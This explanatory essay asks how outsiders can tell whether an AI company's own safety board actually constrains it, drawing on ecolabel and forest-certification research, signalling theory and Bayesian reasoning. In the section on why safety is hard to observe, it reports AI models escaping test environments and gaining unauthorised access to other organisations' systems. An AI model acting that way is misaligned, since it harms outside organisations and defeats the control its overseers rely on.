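# How to tell whether a company-created AI safety board constrains the company

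## What is a company-created AI safety board, and when is it evidence of anything?

A company-created AI safety board is a body that an AI company sets up to advise on, review or decide questions about the safety of its systems. The term covers bodies that companies call councils, committees, trusts or authorities. Some are made up of outside experts who meet a few times a year, and others of the company's own directors. A few hold legal powers over the company. A board's decision rights are the things it can do on its own authority, which may include seeing information, advising, publishing its views, and delaying or vetoing a decision.

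Such boards matter more where the law requires little. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about frontier models, which are among the most capable models at the time of their release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed, among other things, to have an independent committee of directors to oversee safety controls.

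Outsiders therefore have to judge how strongly a board's existence suggests that the company is constrained. A board that can hold back a release may look much the same on a website as one that mainly lends the company credibility, with a similar name and equally distinguished members. Buyers of timber, fish and coffee have faced a version of this problem for decades, because some of the labels on those goods come from the industries they are supposed to check. These labels have a longer history than AI safety boards, and researchers have studied them more.

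### Five forms of board

AI companies have created, or plan to create, boards of five kinds.

- An advisory council gives opinions and leaves the decisions to the company. OpenAI has one on well-being and AI, and OpenAI wrote in introducing it: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".
- A committee of the company's directors belongs to the board of directors, the body that supervises management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an example.
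- An external review body is a separate legal entity that rules or comments on the company's decisions, as Meta's Oversight Board does for posts on Facebook and Instagram.
- A trust with power to appoint directors takes no product decisions, but chooses some of the people who supervise those who do. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works this way.
- A standards body shared by several companies writes common rules for them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

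A safety board's form determines less about its power than one might expect. An advisory council with the right to publish can embarrass a company into changing course. A committee of directors may only be able to make recommendations at first, then gain more power under the same name. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it acquired the authority to delay launches, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). A trust may have considerable power over who sits on the board of directors but no say over an upcoming release. To know what a safety board can do, one has to examine a longer list of choices about how it is set up.

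### The choices a company makes when it designs a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the choices involved in designing a board under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. The paper uses "ethics boards" to mean bodies that reduce the risks of AI to society, and its list applies to safety boards generally.

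They list six possible responsibilities: advising the directors, overseeing model releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and serving as a contact for whistleblowers. A company can give its board any of these and withhold the rest. A board that only interprets principles may do so well for years without anyone consulting it about a launch.

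An AI safety board may be internal to the company or a separate legal entity. Employees staff an internal board, so it can more easily find out what is going on, but senior management or the directors can disband it, and its members have little protection if they argue for something unwelcome. An external board can hold the company to a contract, and its members are less exposed to the company's internal incentives, but information reaches them more slowly. Even with a binding contract, the board cannot force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of refusing is liability for breach of contract. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expected few companies to accept an external board because of the independence they would give up. If they are right, accepting one is more informative than a commitment most companies would make.

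Membership covers how people join, how they leave, and how much time they give. The company's directors can pick the initial members or leave the choice to a special formation committee. If the board then fills its own vacancies, the company has less chance to steer it over the years. The paper recommends that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, and that a company never be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. As for time, the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had two official meetings a year, and members were paid $5,000 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Members who meet that rarely can discuss a company's general direction, but they can hardly go through the test results for every new model.

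A board's decision rules can determine whether it ever acts. If a board of ten needs a two-thirds majority of all its members, it needs seven votes, so when three members are absent, one dissenter can block any decision. If the rule counts only the members present, five of those seven votes are enough. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warned that high thresholds can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board which can meet only at the company's request may be unable to respond to an emergency. The rules also need to specify whether the company may override a decision, and under what conditions.

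The last heading, resources, covers money, information and outside expertise. Direct funding from the company gives it leverage over the board, so the paper favors indirect funding. Information is probably the harder problem. A company can withhold a finding, overemphasise a reassuring one, send material late, or bury the important page in a long document, sometimes unintentionally. The paper recommends combining several sources and cross-checking them, and it rates internal auditors and external reviewers as the most objective.

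This is very useful as a list of options but less useful as a test, because it is based on reasoning from a handful of existing boards, without measuring whether boards with a given feature had reduced any risk. The paper also concludes that having a board is not sufficient, and that most of a board's value depends on its members' willingness and ability. Outsiders can read a board's charter, but its members' willingness is much harder for them to judge.

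### Why safety is hard to observe, and how certification divides the work

Users can learn within an hour whether an AI system is fast and writes well, but not whether it is safe. The worst failures are rare, so even a careless company can go a long time without one. Using the product also does not reveal whether the company ran its tests properly or what it did about the results. Economists call such products credence goods because buyers cannot judge their quality even after buying them.

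In 2026, for example, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. Mascellino describes all of these as disclosures by the companies, so the public's knowledge depended on what the companies found and chose to report. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a more troubling New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. During those months, a customer comparing AI companies would not have known about the dismissed warnings, perhaps the most relevant fact about OpenAI.

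Buyers can't tell by looking at a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest, so timber sellers use certification. The aim is assurance, meaning justified confidence that a company meets a stated standard, based on evidence an outsider can rely on. Certification schemes usually divide the work among several organisations. A standard setter writes the rules, a certifier audits the company against them and grants or refuses the label, and an accreditor checks and licenses the certifiers. The sponsor, which founds or runs the label, may be an industry association, an independent body or a government. An audit counts as third-party if the certifier is separate from both the company and the standard setter.

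The roles are separate because each can fail in its own way. A careful audit against weak rules produces an accurate certificate that means very little. Strict rules achieve no more if the certifier is lenient. Schemes add an accreditor because a lenient certifier may well attract more clients than a strict one. Someone who sees a label on a product is relying on all three organisations, usually without knowing their names.

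AI companies have so far copied only part of this arrangement. Under the September accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and the committee of directors, which receives reports from all the others. The outside auditor resembles a certifier. The companies themselves are the standard setters, since they also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. None of the four layers is an accreditor, so outsiders have nobody to ask whether a particular auditor is competent.

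### Legitimacy laundering

When outsiders cannot see the quality of the work, a company can benefit from appearing to be checked even if it isn't. Legitimacy laundering is the use of a body's reputation to make a company's decisions look checked when the body does not affect them. For example, a company might appoint a council of eminent scientists, release exactly what it would have released anyway, and mention the council whenever a critic complains.

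The idea comes from organisational sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure, roughly its chart of offices and programmes and the goals that connect them, from its people's daily work. They argued that many formal structures spread because society has come to expect them, whereas prevailing theories held that they spread because they coordinate complicated work effectively. Adopting an expected department makes an organisation look rational and responsible, reduces its risk of looking negligent, and helps it find money and support, whether or not the department improves anything.

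Their examples still apply. Companies commission economic analyses that possibly no one reads or believes, but the analyses reassure investors and, after a failure, help managers show that they were prudent. Companies also set up safety departments and post no-smoking signs, and the signs protect against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them.

Meyer and Rowan called the resulting gap between structure and work decoupling. The gap persists because organisations avoid inspection that would expose it, either by keeping evaluation to a minimum or by turning it into a ceremony. Trustees, accrediting agencies and governments often accept credentials at face value because that is less trouble than checking. The gap opens most easily where output is, in their words, "difficult to appraise". Customers and governments can examine each car a manufacturer sells and discredit a bad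 one more easily than they can discredit a high school graduate. For the reasons above, AI safety is more like education than car manufacturing in this respect.

A safety board can be decoupled from the company's decisions without anyone acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", and thought it might even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts in a muddled situation. The members of a decoupled board may work hard and believe in what they do, and so may the executives who appointed them, so sincerity is poor evidence that the board constrains the company. Better evidence would be a connection between the board and the company's decisions, such as a release that waited because the board had not finished its review. Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test, and drew many of their examples from schools,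 hospitals and public agencies. They give a reason to suspect that a board might be decoupled, but they don't show that any particular board is.

### When a feature separates careful companies from careless ones

A signal is an observable act or feature that is likelier, or cheaper, for a careful company than for a careless one. The usual textbook case is a university degree, which can tell an employer something about an applicant even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find the degree easier to get. The same reasoning applies to boards. A feature separates the two kinds of company only if

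cost to a careful company < value of being trusted < cost to a careless company.

If both costs are below the value of trust, both companies adopt the feature, and if both are above it, neither does. In either case, an outsider cannot tell the companies apart by whether they adopted it.

The following figures are illustrative, in arbitrary units. Being trusted is worth 10 to each company.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
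|---|---|---|
| Cost of an advisory council | 1 | 1 |
| Value of trust minus that cost | 9 | 9 |
| Cost of a board that can delay unsafe releases | 3 | 15 |
| Value of trust minus that cost | 7 | −5 |

The advisory council costs each company 1, mostly in fees and some executives' time. Because both companies create one, the public can't use it to tell them apart. Neither can then safely drop its council, because a company without one would look negligent, so both keep paying for it. Meyer and Rowan reach the same outcome by a different argument.

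The board with power to delay releases is different because it burdens a careless company more than a careful one. A careful company seldom proposes an unsafe release, so it loses only 3 from slower decisions and the occasional mistaken delay. Since the trust it gains is worth 10, it comes out 7 ahead. A careless company would gain the same 10 but lose 15, because the board would hold up launch after launch while competitors moved. It therefore chooses not to have such a board, and the public can now tell the two companies apart by whether they have one.

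This result depends on how much trust is worth. If a stock market listing or a large government contract raises the value of trust from 10 to 20, the careless company gains 5 by creating the powerful board, and the public can no longer use the board to tell the two companies apart. The board still constrains the careless company, because it delays unsafe releases. If the value of trust instead drops to 2, neither company creates the powerful board, so its absence does not prove that a company is careless.

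The more serious worry is that a careless company can easily imitate a careful one. It can appoint its friends to the board, keep awkward test results from them, and reserve the right to dissolve the board. If these precautions reduce the company's loss from having a board from 15 to 4, it will create one, with a charter that may read almost word for word like the careful company's. The board then neither constrains the company nor helps the public tell whether the company is careful. The power to delay a release is therefore informative only when the rules on appointment, access to information and dissolution make it hard to fake.

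According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the six companies in the White House accord have committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. This may well make all six safer, but if all six keep the dates, having an auditor and a committee will not distinguish any one of them from the others. The companies can still differ in what the pledges leave open. Stan notes that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company that publicly set a deadline for a completed audit would be making a commitment that the others had not.

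### How far a feature should move an outsider's opinion

Most features of real boards are only more common among boards that constrain their companies than among boards that don't, so few separate companies as cleanly as in the example. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much such a feature should change the probability that a board constrains its company.

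Take an outsider who thinks, before looking at any details, that there is a 40% chance that a given board constrains its company. The figure is again only an illustration, as are those that follow. Among 100 such boards, 40 constrain and 60 do not. Now the outsider learns that the board has some common feature, perhaps a page of eminent members, which is present in 90% of constraining boards and 80% of the others. That makes 36 constraining boards with the feature and 48 others with it. The chance that this board is one of the 36 is

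0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 43%.

The outsider has moved by three percentage points. Compare a rarer feature, such as a documented power to delay releases, and suppose that 60% of constraining boards have it and 10% of the others. Then 24 constraining boards have the feature and only 6 others do:

0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%.

The rarer feature is much better evidence that a board constrains its company, even though four in ten constraining boards lack it. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more common a feature is among constraining boards than among the others. That ratio is six to one for the rarer feature and nine to eight for eminent members. The absence of eminent members is more informative than their presence. Only 4 constraining boards lack them, against 12 of the others, so their absence lowers the estimated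 chance that a board constrains its company from 40% to 25%.

A clean safety record is no better as evidence than the page of eminent members. If the yearly chance of a severe accident is 1% at a company whose board constrains it and 5% at other companies, then a year without one raises the probability that the board constrains the company from 40% to about 41%.

Long lists of good practices deserve some suspicion, because weak features add up only if each provides new information. Ten independent features, each as weak as the page listing eminent members, would together raise the outsider's estimate from 40% to about 68%. But a company can easily copy all ten from the same governance template. If any company that adopts one adopts them all, the ten together provide only as much evidence as one, and the estimate should stay at 43%.

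The calculation also depends on whether the outsider has seen the power to delay releases in a binding charter or only in a press release. Suppose the power appears in the charters of 60% of constraining boards and 10% of non-constraining ones, while companies publicly claim it for 60% of constraining boards and 40% of non-constraining ones. An outsider who starts with a 40% probability that the board constrains the company should raise it to 80% after reading the charter, but only to 50% after reading just the press release.

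## Do labels founded by industry have weaker rules than independent ones?

Labels founded by industry have modestly weaker rules on average than independent ones, mainly in how they check the companies that use them. Ecolabels, which mark products as better for the environment, are useful for this comparison because there are hundreds of them, with sponsors ranging from trade associations to environmental charities. Because the difference is modest, shoppers can't reliably judge a label's rules by its sponsor alone.

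There are good reasons to expect industry labels to have weak rules. A trade association depends on its members' fees, and its members want a label that most of them can earn cheaply. Since shoppers can't see how strict the rules are, a lax label may sell products nearly as well as a strict one. An environmental charity has donors who may leave if its label proves weak, and an independent standard setter has little to offer except its label's credibility. Governments have mixed motives, because they want environmental results but also tend to count a voluntary programme as a success when many companies join it. *The institutional design of ecolabels* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2017) sets out these incentives and then compares them with labels' actual rules.

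### The rules of 189 ecolabels

Darnall and colleagues started from the Ecolabel Index, the largest directory of ecolabels, which listed 436 in January 2013. They kept the 352 that had their headquarters in an OECD country, were still operating in July 2014 and gave contact details online. The directory already held complete information on 87 of these. The researchers sent an online survey to the managers of the other 265, and 102 replied. The final sample was 189 labels, of which 117 were sponsored by independent organizations, 41 by industry and 31 by government.

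The managers answered yes-or-no questions about their label's rules. The table gives the share of labels that Darnall and colleagues counted as having each rule.

| Rule | Industry | Independent | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply performance data | 93% | 79% | 90% |
| Sponsor assesses the label's environmental or social impact | 46% | 70% | 71% |
| Companies must improve over time | 44% | 62% | 61% |
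| Ongoing third-party audits | 49% | 64% | 68% |
| Third-party certification | 54% | 68% | 55% |
| Companies must report how they correct failures | 68% | 80% | 65% |
| Audit or assessment reports are public | 24% | 38% | 36% |

For six of the seven rules, industry labels are 12 to 24 percentage points less likely than independent ones to have the rule. The exception is performance data, which industry labels are somewhat more likely to require, although that difference is significant only at the 10% level. But industry sponsors are much less likely to assess what their label achieves, so a company can report data without anyone deciding whether its results are good enough.

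Darnall and colleagues reported that industry and independent labels differed significantly at the 5% level on impact assessment, improvement over time, third-party audits and third-party certification, but not on correcting failures or publishing reports. Significance at this level means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The evidence on audits and certification is probably a little weaker than reported, since a two-sided test on the counts implied by the percentages gives a p-value of about 0.1 for each, above the 0.05 cutoff. With only 41 industry labels, the estimates are also imprecise. The true share of industry labels that require third-party audits could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 64%.

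The managers had some reason to answer yes because they were describing their own labels, and the researchers did not check whether anyone enforced the rules. The questions also did not distinguish required reports on correcting failures from recommended ones, or annual audits from audits every five years. The comparison did not adjust for a label's sector, age or size. If industry labels are more common in sectors where auditing is difficult, the sector may explain part of the gap.

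Industry labels were underrepresented in the survey, making up 29.8% of the population but only 21.7% of the sample. Darnall and colleagues argue that managers of weak industry labels were the most likely to ignore the survey, so the real gap in rule strength is larger than the measured one. This is plausible, but managers of weak independent labels had a similar reason not to respond. Darnall and colleagues counter that managers of independent labels tended to provide more information however strong their rules were, but this is an impression from running the survey and is hard to verify.

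### How little the sponsor reveals

Suppose an outsider thinks that a label is equally likely to be independent or industry-run, and then learns that it requires third-party audits. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is independent becomes

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.49) ≈ 57%.

The outsider has learned very little about who runs the label.

People usually know a label's sponsor and want to predict its rules, but the sponsor doesn't help much with that either. Of the 158 labels with an industry or independent sponsor, about 95 require third-party audits. Guessing that every independent label requires them and no industry label does would get 62 of the 158 wrong, compared with 63 for ignoring the sponsor and guessing that all the labels do.

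Knowing the founder is even less useful for AI safety boards, because companies create all of them. The differences among industry labels are more relevant. About half of those in the survey require third-party audits and about a quarter require public reports, so an industry founder does not rule out either. It is better to look for the rules themselves, especially the one on public reports, because it lets outsiders check the others. Only 34% of all the labels in the survey require public reports.

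### Good procedure at 123 international labels

Van der Ven (2015), in *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, measured how closely labels follow accepted good practice, which covers more than auditing. The study included all 123 environmental labels that met its criteria in 2013, chiefly that the label operated in more than one country. Van der Ven drew an index of 38 recommendations from ten published guidelines on how to run a label, issued by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the ISEAL Alliance, an association of labelling organisations. The recommendations include making standards public, consulting the people they affect and penalising companies that break them.

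Each label received zero, one or two points per recommendation, for no, partial or full compliance. Its score was its total divided by the maximum it could have earned, so a score of 1 meant full compliance. Van der Ven worked mostly from the labels' public documents. This avoids relying wholly on managers' accounts but may favour organisations that document their work well. A second researcher independently scored a sample of the labels as a check.

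Scores ran from 0.12 to 0.97, with an average of 0.54. The Forest Stewardship Council came first with 0.97, followed by the sugar cane label Bonsucro with 0.93 and the Marine Stewardship Council with 0.92. Two farming labels, LEAF and UTZ, shared fourth place with 0.89. Sector averages ranged from 0.34 for cosmetics to 0.76 for commodities such as sugar, though each covers only a few labels.

Van der Ven then used regression analysis to estimate how a label's origins relate to its score when other features, such as its sector and its size, stay the same. A label counted as industry-funded if an existing company or industry association had provided more than half of its initial money. It counted as having an environmental group behind it if one or more such groups had provided more than half of the money or the impetus to create it. The results, on a logarithmic scale, were:

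- industry funding: −0.179, with a standard error of 0.190
- founding by an environmental group: 0.625, with a standard error of 0.237

For a label with the average score of 0.54, the first figure means a fall to about 0.50, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The second means a rise to about 0.69.

The estimate is too uncertain to show that industry money is harmless. The data are consistent with a fall from 0.54 to 0.40, but also with a rise to 0.59. Industry-funded labels also did significantly worse in two of the index's ten categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.10 lower for rigour, which includes competent auditors and thorough checks, and 0.12 lower for relevance, which includes having experts help write the standards. They did no worse on transparency or impartiality, where one might have expected industry influence to show.

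Van der Ven found this pattern worrying because the public rarely looks closely at auditors or the experts behind a standard. A sponsor could publish its rules, consult widely and still run a label that demands little of companies. This resembles what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, where the visible procedures are in good order but the checks behind them are weaker.

The benefit of an environmental group's backing is easier to see in the data than the harm of industry money. Labels backed by such a group scored higher on measures including rigour, impartiality and consultation, and non-profit labels scored higher than for-profit ones. These results don't prove that environmental groups make labels better, since the groups may choose to back projects that were already promising. The index, which combines ten guidelines, may also favour labels close to the organisations behind those guidelines,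 as its categories mirror ISEAL's own principles. Van der Ven argues that combining the guidelines keeps any one organisation's view from dominating.

### Why both studies can be right

The studies group labels differently. Darnall and colleagues classified each label under one sponsor. Van der Ven allowed a label to have both industry funding and backing from an environmental group, as the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil does. Van der Ven's industry-funded labels therefore include joint projects, which may well have stronger rules than labels that a trade association runs alone.

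The two studies also used different comparison groups. Darnall and colleagues compared industry labels with independent labels and, separately, with government labels. Van der Ven compared them with all labels that lacked majority industry funding, including those of for-profit certifiers, which tend to score poorly. Their low scores make industry funding look less bad.

Where the two studies measured similar things, their results mostly agree. Darnall and colleagues found third-party audits less common among industry labels, and van der Ven found lower rigour among industry-funded ones. Neither found a significant difference in openness to the public. Together, these results suggest that industry sponsors cut back on checking companies more than on publishing information or consulting the public. In van der Ven's data, the presence of an environmental group was more informative than the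 presence of industry money, so it may also be useful to ask who else took part in founding a label. An outsider can ask the same about an AI safety board, for instance whether any organisation with its own reputation at stake helped to write the charter.

Neither study measured how demanding the standards themselves were. Van der Ven points out that two labels could follow good practice equally well even if one had much less rigorous standards than the other.

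### When an industry label joins a stricter one

A weak label might still be useful if it attracted companies that would never meet a strict one, but it might also draw companies away from the strict one. Both are possible when industry responds to an existing label with its own, as happened with green buildings. The non-profit behind the LEED standard restricted the use of certain plastics and forest products, and a coalition of industry groups attacked the standard and promoted the weaker Green Globes instead.

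Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, built a mathematical model to find out when the overall effect is good or bad. In the model, a large number of firms can each reduce their environmental damage by some amount *s*. Doing so costs a firm θ per unit, and θ is higher for some firms than for others. Consumers will pay a price p(*s*) for a product if a label assures them of the improvement. Without a label they can't tell which firms have improved, so no firm bothers. If a label requires an improvement of *s*, a firm adopts it when

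p(*s*) − θ*s* > p(0),

or in other words when the higher price more than covers the cost.

A stricter standard achieves more at each firm that adopts it, but fewer firms adopt it. The environmental group chooses the standard that maximises total improvement (the standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it), while the trade association chooses the one that maximises the industry's total profit. When only one of them offers a label, the label is stricter if it comes from the environmental group, under most of the usual assumptions about how costs vary.

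In Fischer and Lyon's example, firms' costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 and the price is p(*s*) = ln(1 + *s*). The last column below follows from their figures.

| Labels on offer | Standard | Share of firms | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental group's only | 9.0 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Trade association's only | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both: environmental group's | 9.0 | 8.4% | |
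| Both: trade association's | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 for the two together |

When the trade association adds its label to the environmental group's, 7.2% of all firms switch from the strict label to the weak one, and each provides about 7.5 fewer units of environmental benefit. Another 35.1% of firms, previously unlabeled, now provide 1.53 units each. The loss and the gain each average about 0.54 units across all firms, so the environment is no better off even though the share of firms with a label has more than tripled. Fischer and Lyon proved that the two effects always cancel when costs are spread evenly.

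In simulations with other cost patterns, the industry label usually did harm when most firms had similar costs, because the two labels then competed for the same firms. In one simulation, where consumers paid a large premium for even a modest improvement, the environmental group attracted 80% of firms on its own but only 20% once the trade association had entered, and it also loosened its standard. Total improvement fell in every simulation in which the environmental group loosened its standard. The industry label tended to help when a few specialists could improve cheaply and most firms could not, because it gave the majority a standard they could meet.

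The industry's profits never fall when it adds its own label, whatever happens to the environment, so the launch of such a label is poor evidence that it will do any good.

The model assumes that labels are always accurate and that consumers know exactly what each one requires, so the harm does not depend on deception or confusion. The results are limited by the further assumptions that each sponsor can offer only one standard, that what consumers pay for one label does not depend on what the other requires, and that no firm is large enough to influence the market. Frontier AI has a handful of very large companies, so the figures don't apply to it. The mechanism might still apply if a company under pressure to accept a demanding outside check can relieve that pressure by creating a milder one of its own.

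### When the trade association sets the stricter standard

Trade associations don't always prefer the weaker standard. *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016) revises the model to include two types of firm, one with low costs of improvement and one with high costs. Consumers now differ in how much they will pay for quality, and the price of a product with the stricter label depends partly on what the weaker label offers.

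If each sponsor can offer only one standard, the environmental group's is normally stricter than the trade association's. The trade association's can be stricter when costs differ widely between the two types of firm and the association would have chosen an exclusive label even without a rival. An exclusive label, which only low-cost firms can earn, benefits those firms by keeping labelled products scarce and therefore expensive. In that case, the environmental group offers the basic label and makes it as strict as the high-cost firms can afford to meet.

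A stricter standard can still produce a smaller benefit. In the model, a trade association with the only label on the market may set a higher standard than an environmental group would in its place. The association's label then achieves less in total, because the environmental group would have preferred a lower standard that more firms could meet.

Sponsors may also offer several tiers, as LEED does with its silver, gold and platinum levels. With tiers, the model has only one stable outcome, in which both sponsors offer the same two tiers, each set at the standard that is most profitable for one type of firm. The environmental group can't make the top tier stricter, because the low-cost firms would switch to the trade association's more profitable version. The group does raise the bottom tier, which the trade association would rather keep low to protect the premium on the top one. The environment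 still ends up worse off than if the environmental group had offered the only label. Fischer and Lyon reached the same conclusion in the published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (2019), and found that it holds when new producers can enter the market.

*A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabels*, another version of the model, reaches a different result, in which each sponsor offers a single standard and the trade association's is stricter. Fischer and Lyon considered a similar division in 2016 but rejected it as unstable, because a slight mistake by one sponsor would lead the other to change what it offered. Yet in the 2016 model, firms meet the same two standards under either arrangement, and only the names on the labels differ. The models are therefore more useful for explaining why a label's founder can be a misleading guide to its strictness than for predicting which sponsor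 will be stricter. Fischer and Lyon wrote in 2014 that they knew of no real case in which the industry's label was stricter.

### When buyers look beyond the sponsor

Real consumers know much less than the ones in these models. Darnall and colleagues cite research in which 40% of people in the United Kingdom said they did not know exactly what the European Union's flower label meant. People in that position have to rely on something simpler, such as whether they trust the sponsor.

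Cardiff University researchers and the Future Foundation, a consumer strategy company, asked 1,278 people in the United Kingdom how far they trusted government, environmental groups and private companies to provide credible information on climate change. They then showed respondents five labels and asked whether each would influence what they bought. The labels differed in their sponsors and in whether a third party certified the products.

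People who trusted government and environmental groups were more likely to say they would use those sponsors' labels, whether or not the labels had third-party certification. For example, people who trusted government were more inclined to use the EU's energy rating, which had no third-party certification.

The survey included two labels that the researchers classed as business-sponsored: the Soil Association's organic standard, which requires third-party certification, and the Mobius loop, the recycling symbol with three arrows, which does not. For each point lower that people scored on a five-point scale of trust in business, they were roughly 19% more inclined to use the organic label. Their inclination to use the Mobius loop did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that third-party certification can help a distrusted sponsor win people over.

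That conclusion rests largely on a comparison of two labels that differ in many ways besides certification. Organic food and recycling appeal to people for different reasons, and shoppers may not know that anyone certifies the organic label. People who distrusted business were also more inclined to use the government labels and the Forest Stewardship Council's, so they may have been keener on ecolabels in general. The survey also recorded what people said they would buy, which may differ from what they actually buy.

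If the pattern is real, a company that the public distrusts has a reason to pay for outside checks, because they may win over sceptics. A company with a trusted name, or with trusted people on the board it created, may gain much less from them, since the people who trust it are the least likely to ask whether anyone has checked.

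## Did the rival forest labels change what happened in forests?

Forest labels have slowed the clearing of natural forest in some places and made no measurable difference in others. The most informative comparison comes from a study of Chile, where three private schemes banned such clearing at about the same time. The scheme that companies and environmental groups wrote together reduced clearing the most, and the one that industry wrote without those groups reduced it the least. The study can't show that joint rule-making was the reason.

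Forests are a useful test because maps made years apart show where natural forest has disappeared, regardless of what the owner told an auditor. The ecolabel surveys in the previous section measured only rules and procedures.

### Who writes the rules and who votes

Two forest labels operate worldwide, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) is FSC's main rival in the United States, and PEFC has endorsed it since 2005. The table's sources are the history in the Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* (2011), what FSC and SFI publish about their own governance, and PEFC's *30th General Assembly Minutes* (2024).

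| | FSC | SFI | PEFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | WWF and other non-governmental organisations, 1993 | The US forest industry's trade association, 1994 | European landowner groups |
| Who writes the rules | Members set policy, and regional or national standards adapt it | Expert groups recommend changes, and the board approves them | National schemes write their own, and PEFC endorses those that meet its benchmarks |
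| Who votes | Members in environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the vote | 18 directors, six each from the environmental, social and economic sectors | National bodies and international stakeholder members |

FSC's members meet in a General Assembly every three years. FSC's voting rules require 66.66% of the overall vote to pass a motion, and more than half of the voting power in each of the three chambers must be present. A chamber that opposes a motion as a bloc holds a third of the vote, so it needs only a few allies in the other two to defeat it. It can also prevent a quorum by staying away. Timber companies therefore can't write FSC's rules on their own, but they and the environmental groups each come very close to having a veto.

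SFI divides its board into similar thirds, but the directors' employers are more informative than the sector names. SFI's listed environmental directors include senior people from Nature Conservancy Canada and the International Union for Conservation of Nature. They also include the heads of the Society of American Foresters and the International Society of Arboriculture, professional associations for people who manage forests and trees. The social directors include a university's head of forest assets and the education director of a state forestry association. These directors may well be independent-minded, but their employers have less reason to quarrel with timber companies than a campaign group would.

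Industry is more visible in PEFC's assembly. At its May 2024 meeting, 18 international stakeholder members attended or voted by proxy, and all of them were timber and paper companies or associations of producers and forest owners. An international trade union federation and a community forestry organisation sent apologies. The assembly approved new requirements for the certifiers that audit forests, with 91 votes in favour, four abstentions and none recorded against. National bodies also vote and have their own members, so the stakeholder attendance list doesn't measure industry's full influence.

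The Congressional Research Service compared two schemes, FSC and SFI. In both, forest owners pay independent certifiers to audit them, first to get a certificate and then to keep it. An owner that doesn't comply should not get or keep a certificate, but in practice a problem leads first to a plan for correcting it. SFI's certifiers publish audit summaries that describe failures to conform and the planned corrections. Someone who disputes a certificate can complain to the certifier and then appeal to the accreditor. Because all these schemes are voluntary, an owner that fails an audit can lose at most the label and any customers who insist on it.

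### How competition changed the rules

SFI began with few checks. According to the Congressional Research Service, representatives of the wood products industry developed the first version without outsiders, and companies could choose which criteria to measure and then report on their own compliance. But in *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, a favourable account of the scheme's first seven years, Sampson writes that conservationists and scientists helped with the design and that outside observers took part from the earliest stages. The lack of independent checking is less disputed. BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reported that the trade association had been criticised because SFI did not include independent certification.

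SFI's rules then became stricter in several steps. From 1998 companies could choose to hire outside auditors. In 2001 a 15-member board took over the standard, with its seats split equally among conservation groups, industry, and academics and other professionals. Companies that chose an outside audit now had to publish a summary. The board separated legally from the trade association in January 2002 and set higher qualifications for auditors that year. One of the board's first decisions was to require companies to plan how to protect known sites with critically imperilled species.

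The trade association had a commercial reason to give up control of SFI. Sampson wrote that market research had shown that running SFI internally limited its credibility. That motive doesn't make the separation a sham, and the new board did tighten the rules. But outside audits began three years before the board existed, and the Congressional Research Service attributes both the new structure and the new rules to market pressure from FSC. Competition may therefore have caused both, in which case the separation deserves only part of the credit for the stricter rules.

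Independence was not enough to bring SFI's standards up to FSC's in the following years. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compared the two labels' US rules on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The labels covered a similar range of issues, and neither changed its range much. Both became more prescriptive about what owners must do, but FSC did so by more, and the gap widened.

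The difference between FSC and SFI is clearest in the wording of their rules. In the rules that Judge-Lord and colleagues compared, FSC required the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples, while SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to recognise their rights. FSC restricted logging in old-growth forest and required some restoration, while SFI asked companies to support conservation programmes. The requirements that FSC added over the period were also more likely to cost companies money, whereas many of SFI's additions may have benefited them.

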